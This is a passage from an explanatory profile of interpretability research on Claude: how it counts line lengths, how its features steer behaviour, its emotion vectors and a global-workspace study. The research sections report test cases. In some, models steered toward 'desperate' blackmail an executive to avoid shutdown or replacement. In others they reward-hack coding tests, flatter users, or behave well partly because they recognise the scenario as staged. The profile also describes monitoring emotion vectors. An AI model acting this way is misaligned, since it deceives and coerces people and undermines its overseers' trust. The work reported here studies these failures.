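They then averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve is a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface along which a model represents a continuous quantity. The ten features mark points along the curve, and the model represents the counts between them by activating neighboring features to different degrees.

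A curve that bends through six dimensions is a good compromise because it keeps the counts distinguishable without using much space. If the counts lay along a straight line, the model would need either very large numbers or very small gaps between neighboring counts. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

A probe that assumed a straight line would have missed this. It predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the model does not store the count along a straight line. The team had begun with probes and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know which quantities to look for.

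To detect the end of a line, the model represents the line width on a second curve, at the newline tokens. Some attention heads, which the paper calls boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. The attention score is therefore high when the line is almost full, whatever its width. A single boundary head does not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

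**Making the decision.** Later layers of the network represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, a three-dimensional version of this boundary ranked a place that needed a newline above one that did not 91% of the time.

Two experiments showed that the model uses this six-dimensional representation of the character count. When the researchers removed it from an early layer, the model's predictions changed greatly only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum example, they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Changing those six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

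Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous newline, but they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly common in code, such as ">>" and "}}".

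### Place cells and the complexity tax

The paper compares the count features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. It compares the features that detect the approaching end of a line to boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. The widening ranges also resemble the way brains represent larger numbers less precisely.

The cells and features resemble each other in what they respond to, but this does not mean that a brain and a transformer calculate position in the same way. The transformer rotates one curve against another because of how its attention heads work. Features are also directions that researchers extract with an algorithm, not physical cells like place cells. The paper calls the analogies imperfect but suggests that the two fields could learn from each other.

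Its other general lesson is that describing a computation through features can carry what the researchers call a "complexity tax". Features break the computation into many small pieces with many connections, so the description can be correct but needlessly complicated. Here, one curve replaced a whole family of features. But the researchers found the curve by hand, using the features as a guide, and this was possible because a character count is easy to measure. They have no general method for finding such shapes, especially for concepts that nobody can measure.

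The choice of task may also help explain the neat result. Models see a lot of text with fixed line widths and predict it well, and the researchers suspect that well-practiced tasks have cleaner mechanisms. Even for this task, they did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

### Results on open models

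Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. In January 2026, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* repeated part of the study. A month later, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared models from five families, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters.

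Most of the models could predict newlines, and the better ones represented position along a smooth curve and had features that peaked at particular counts. Larger models were not always more accurate, as Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of newlines correctly and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 19.7%. T-Tech suggests that the training data made the difference.

Some details differed from Claude. Position was easiest to read in the third layer or later, and as late as the eighteenth in one model, but in Claude it was already clear in the first layers. Three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, so the curves were simpler than Claude's. The test might explain some of these differences, because Anthropic had varied the line width from 15 to 150 characters, but T-Tech kept it at 150. With a fixed width, the number of characters used also determines the number remaining,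 so it is hard to tell with a probe which of the two a model represents.

T-Tech reproduced the representation of position but did not test the rest of the mechanism. It did not look for the heads that compare the count with the width, or change any activations to see whether the predictions changed.

### From perceiving to causing

In an October 2025 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Kauvar asked whether Claude recognizes pictures made of text. They found a feature that was active for eyes in prose, in faces typed with keyboard characters and in SVG, a format that describes drawings as code. In SVG, a circle activated it only after the code had drawn the outline of a face. Weakening another feature, for saying "smile", made the model draw a frown.

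Features that were active just before the model produced a concept worked better for steering than features that responded to the concept in the input. Goel, Kauvar and Nicholas Turner returned to this difference in a June note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), where they asked how to predict which features will change a model's behavior.

Two features for "green" looked almost the same when described in the usual way, by the text that activates them and the words they make more likely. When the model had to name the color of grass, weakening the first feature changed the answer to red, while weakening the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for numerical color codes, and when the prompt asked for the code for green, weakening that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

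To see whether such connections help in general, the researchers ran a small test with Claude Opus 4.7. They gave it ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. Adding the later features to the usual descriptions modestly improved its score, from 0.446 to 0.355, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5.

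They also tried the approach on a safety problem. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced shutdown, but strengthening any of the others did not.

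## What was his part in the research on emotion concepts and the global workspace?

Kauvar was a core contributor to a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, which linked a representation of desperation to blackmail and cheating. He led the analyses of when the emotion representations were active during realistic tasks, and a colleague tested whether they changed the model's behavior. He also co-authored a later paper arguing that Claude has something like the brain's "global workspace".

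### Who did what

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) investigates why language models sometimes appear to have emotional reactions. Unlike Kauvar's two Anthropic papers from 2025, it states who did what. Kauvar, William Saunders and Jack Lindsey did early investigations that inspired the project. For the case studies of realistic behavior, Kauvar led all the work with probes and built the tool for viewing the results, while Lindsey ran the steering experiments. Lindsey, Nicholas Sofroniew and Kauvar led the writing. The acknowledgments list Sam Vesuna, who shared first authorship of the ketamine study with Kauvar, among those thanked for comments.

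### Making the emotion vectors

Representing emotions helps a model learn to predict human writing, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers later train the model to play an assistant, but they cannot specify how it should behave in every situation. The researchers suggest that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

To find these representations, the researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. It wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a student failing to get a scholarship. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and thoughts.

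The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its residual stream from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They calculated each vector as follows:

emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation across all emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, regardless of emotion. The researchers also removed the main directions along which the model's activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents the concept of one emotion. They used these vectors as probes and for steering.

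### Checking what the vectors represent

Sofroniew led most of the checks. In a large collection of other documents, the vectors were most active on passages that illustrated the matching emotion. To rule out the possibility that the vectors were responding only to emotional words, the team also wrote prompts that differed only in a number. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the study, gives an example in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

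Similar emotions had similar vectors. The two main axes of variation correlated with human ratings of how pleasant (r = 0.81) and how intense (r = 0.66) emotions are. The authors treat this only as a sanity check, since a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character, rather than a lasting mood. In conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one expected of the assistant, activity just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

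Runjin Chen led a search for a more persistent emotional state. She and her colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else. It performed well on new dialogues of the same kind. But on ordinary documents it was most active on passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model may still track emotions over a conversation by using attention to retrieve them from earlier text.

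### Preferences

Sofroniew also led an experiment on whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. The researchers wrote 64 activities, paired each with every other in both orders, and asked the model which it would rather do. They used these 4,032 comparisons to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

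Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not while it read the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across the 35 vectors they tested, those that correlated more strongly with preference also changed it more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

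This shows that the vectors can change the model's stated preferences, but not how much they normally do. The added vector was half as large as the model's average activation, ten times the strength that changed the model's behavior in the main blackmail and coding tests.

### Where the vectors were active

Kauvar led the work testing whether the vectors are active in more realistic situations. The team ran the probes on transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios and, for each vector, examined the 50 transcripts in which it was most active during the model's turns. The "surprised" vector peaked when the model found that a user had not attached a contract. The "angry" vector was active while the model considered a request to get more young, low-income players to spend money on a game of chance. The "desperate" vector became active during a coding session when the model noted that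 it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. These are among the strongest examples, so they show what activates the vectors but not how often they are active.

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that an executive is about to restrict or replace it, and that he is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognizes the test so readily that it never resorts to blackmail.

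The "desperate" vector was highly active when the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair secret, so at that point it represented another character's emotion. It was active again when the model reasoned that it had seven minutes left and chose blackmail. It became less active when the model returned to routine email.

The researchers then ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each. In the versions that led to more blackmail, "desperate" activity was higher and "calm" activity was lower, even before the model began its reply. But six versions is a small sample, and a more threatening prompt might increase both desperation and blackmail without one causing the other.

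**Reward hacking** means passing a test with a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. In one case, the model had to write code that added up lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. All the test lists happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, so a formula could give the total without adding them up. "Desperate" activity rose as the model's attempts failed, remained high as it considered the trick, and fell after the tests passed.

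Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. One user believed that a dead grandfather was communicating through flickering lights. The "loving" vector was strongly active while the model affirmed the comfort the user took in this belief, and less active when it explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

### What steering changed

These recordings could not show whether the vectors caused the behavior, so Lindsey steered the model in the same kinds of tests. The table shows the results for one blackmail scenario and the adding task. The steering change equaled 5% of the model's average activation.

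| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. For "calm", the same change in steering lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

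Other emotions had different effects, so the results do not come simply from disturbing the model. Steering toward "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Moderate steering toward "angry" also increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no secret to threaten to reveal.

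When steered toward "desperate" on the adding task, the model cheated, but its reasoning stayed methodical and showed no clear sign of emotion. Its code checked only ten numbers in each list for even spacing, so it could return a wrong total without warning. When steered away from "calm", the model also cheated, but its reasoning contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

Steering the model toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users inappropriately. Steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user claimed to paint events before they happened. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the claim. With strong steering toward "loving", it told the user to think of the paintings as a gift. Steering toward "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but increased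 sycophancy, so developers could not make the model safer in every respect just by making it calmer.

The strongest evidence that desperation normally contributes to blackmail is that steering away from it eliminated blackmail in the main scenario. Even this evidence is imperfect, because steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push the activation below its usual level. The authors say many other representations probably contribute to such complex behavior, and they did not try to identify them all.

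### "Functional emotions" and their critics

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions". They mean that it behaves as a person with a certain emotion might, and that representations of emotion concepts help cause the behavior. They do not claim that it has any subjective experience.

Two psychologists, Amit Goldenberg of Harvard and James Gross of Stanford, object even to this limited use of the word. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that the two main functions of emotions are to help a person interpret a situation and to reorganize how the person thinks and acts in response.

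They accept that Claude responds to the emotional significance of a situation. But they point out that brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, since the pattern can vary between people and situations. A consistent vector for fear therefore looks to them more like a representation of the concept than a state of fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues had already accepted much of this when they recommended reading their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts. The consistency is also partly a result of the method, because averaging the activations over 1,200 stories produces one vector for each emotion, however much they vary from story to story.

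The second objection is harder to answer. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing comparable happens to Claude's processing, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and that Claude's vectors affect its output only as any other part of the context would.

The emotion paper acknowledges that the vectors do not persist as human emotions do. A person who has received terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow the text. The paper suggests that persistence may be the wrong test for a transformer, which can look up earlier information when needed. It says less about attention and speed because its main experiments measured preferences and behavior.

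However, attention can change even if the structure is fixed, because the weights that attention heads assign depend on the residual stream. Adding an emotion vector could therefore change which words the heads attend to. Researchers could test whether steering toward "afraid" makes the heads attend more to threats, and whether the change lasts. Such a change would be close to the evidence that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. They do not require a body or conscious feelings, and they argue that even a group of people can have a collective emotion if a threat changes how the whole group processes information.

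They wrongly attribute the 72% blackmail rate to increasing "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, when steering toward "desperate" alone produced it. This error does not affect their argument.

Some of the dispute is about the word "emotion". In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares it to "memory", a word people use for laptops without implying that laptops experience anything. She thinks a different word would prevent confusion but that a good one is hard to find. She also expects studies of AI to help explain what emotions do in humans. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from a Stanford neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether a language model can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

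### The global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized systems that work in parallel and unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) argues that Claude has representations that play a similar role. Kauvar is the fifth of 16 authors, and the contribution statement credits him, Joshua Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen with regular feedback on the project.

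The researchers found these representations with the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. They then multiplied an activation by its layer's matrix and applied the model's usual step for turning activations into word scores, which gave a ranked list of words.

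Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active representations of this kind throughout the text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

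The lens also helps explain why the researchers needed an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the emotion study. As the released version read a blackmail scenario, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed representations like these, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. Its good behavior may therefore have depended partly on recognizing that the situation was staged.

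Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the work but said it had not fully demonstrated "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace described in the brain theory they helped develop. In response, the researchers added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, which showed that early layers represented the ambiguity and later ones quickly settled on a single interpretation.

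The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that an ambiguous prompt will produce such a change whenever a model commits to one interpretation. His main objection is that the lens selects representations because the model can report them. If the workspace is also defined by what the model can report, no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

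The result on multi-step reasoning is less open to this objection, because how the lens selects representations did not guarantee that removing them would damage reasoning but leave fluent writing intact. Hoel accepts that reportable information may be useful for multi-step reasoning. But this does not show that the theory explains consciousness, and the paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

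### Advice on AI safety

The emotion paper, which Kauvar helped write, ends with advice for AI developers. The advice is the joint position of the paper's 16 authors, who say they are highly uncertain about the best approach.

They suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use. If the "desperate" or "angry" vector became unusually active, the developer could check the model's output more closely or ask a person to review it. This could catch cases like the methodical cheating on the adding task, where the text gave no clear sign of desperation. But the vectors also respond to other people's emotions, so a monitor would have to distinguish a model under pressure from one that is reading an email from someone desperate.

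The authors also warn against simply penalizing a model for expressing negative emotions. The model might keep the representations but learn to conceal them, which could make it more secretive or dishonest in other situations. They did not test this prediction by training a model. They would prefer models to report emotional considerations in their reasoning when these are relevant.

Because the vectors seem to come largely from pretraining, the researchers suggest training models on more examples of people and AI systems responding well to difficulty. They want a model to be honest and warm, like a trusted advisor, and they caution that one with no negative emotion representations might fail to recognize when something is seriously wrong.
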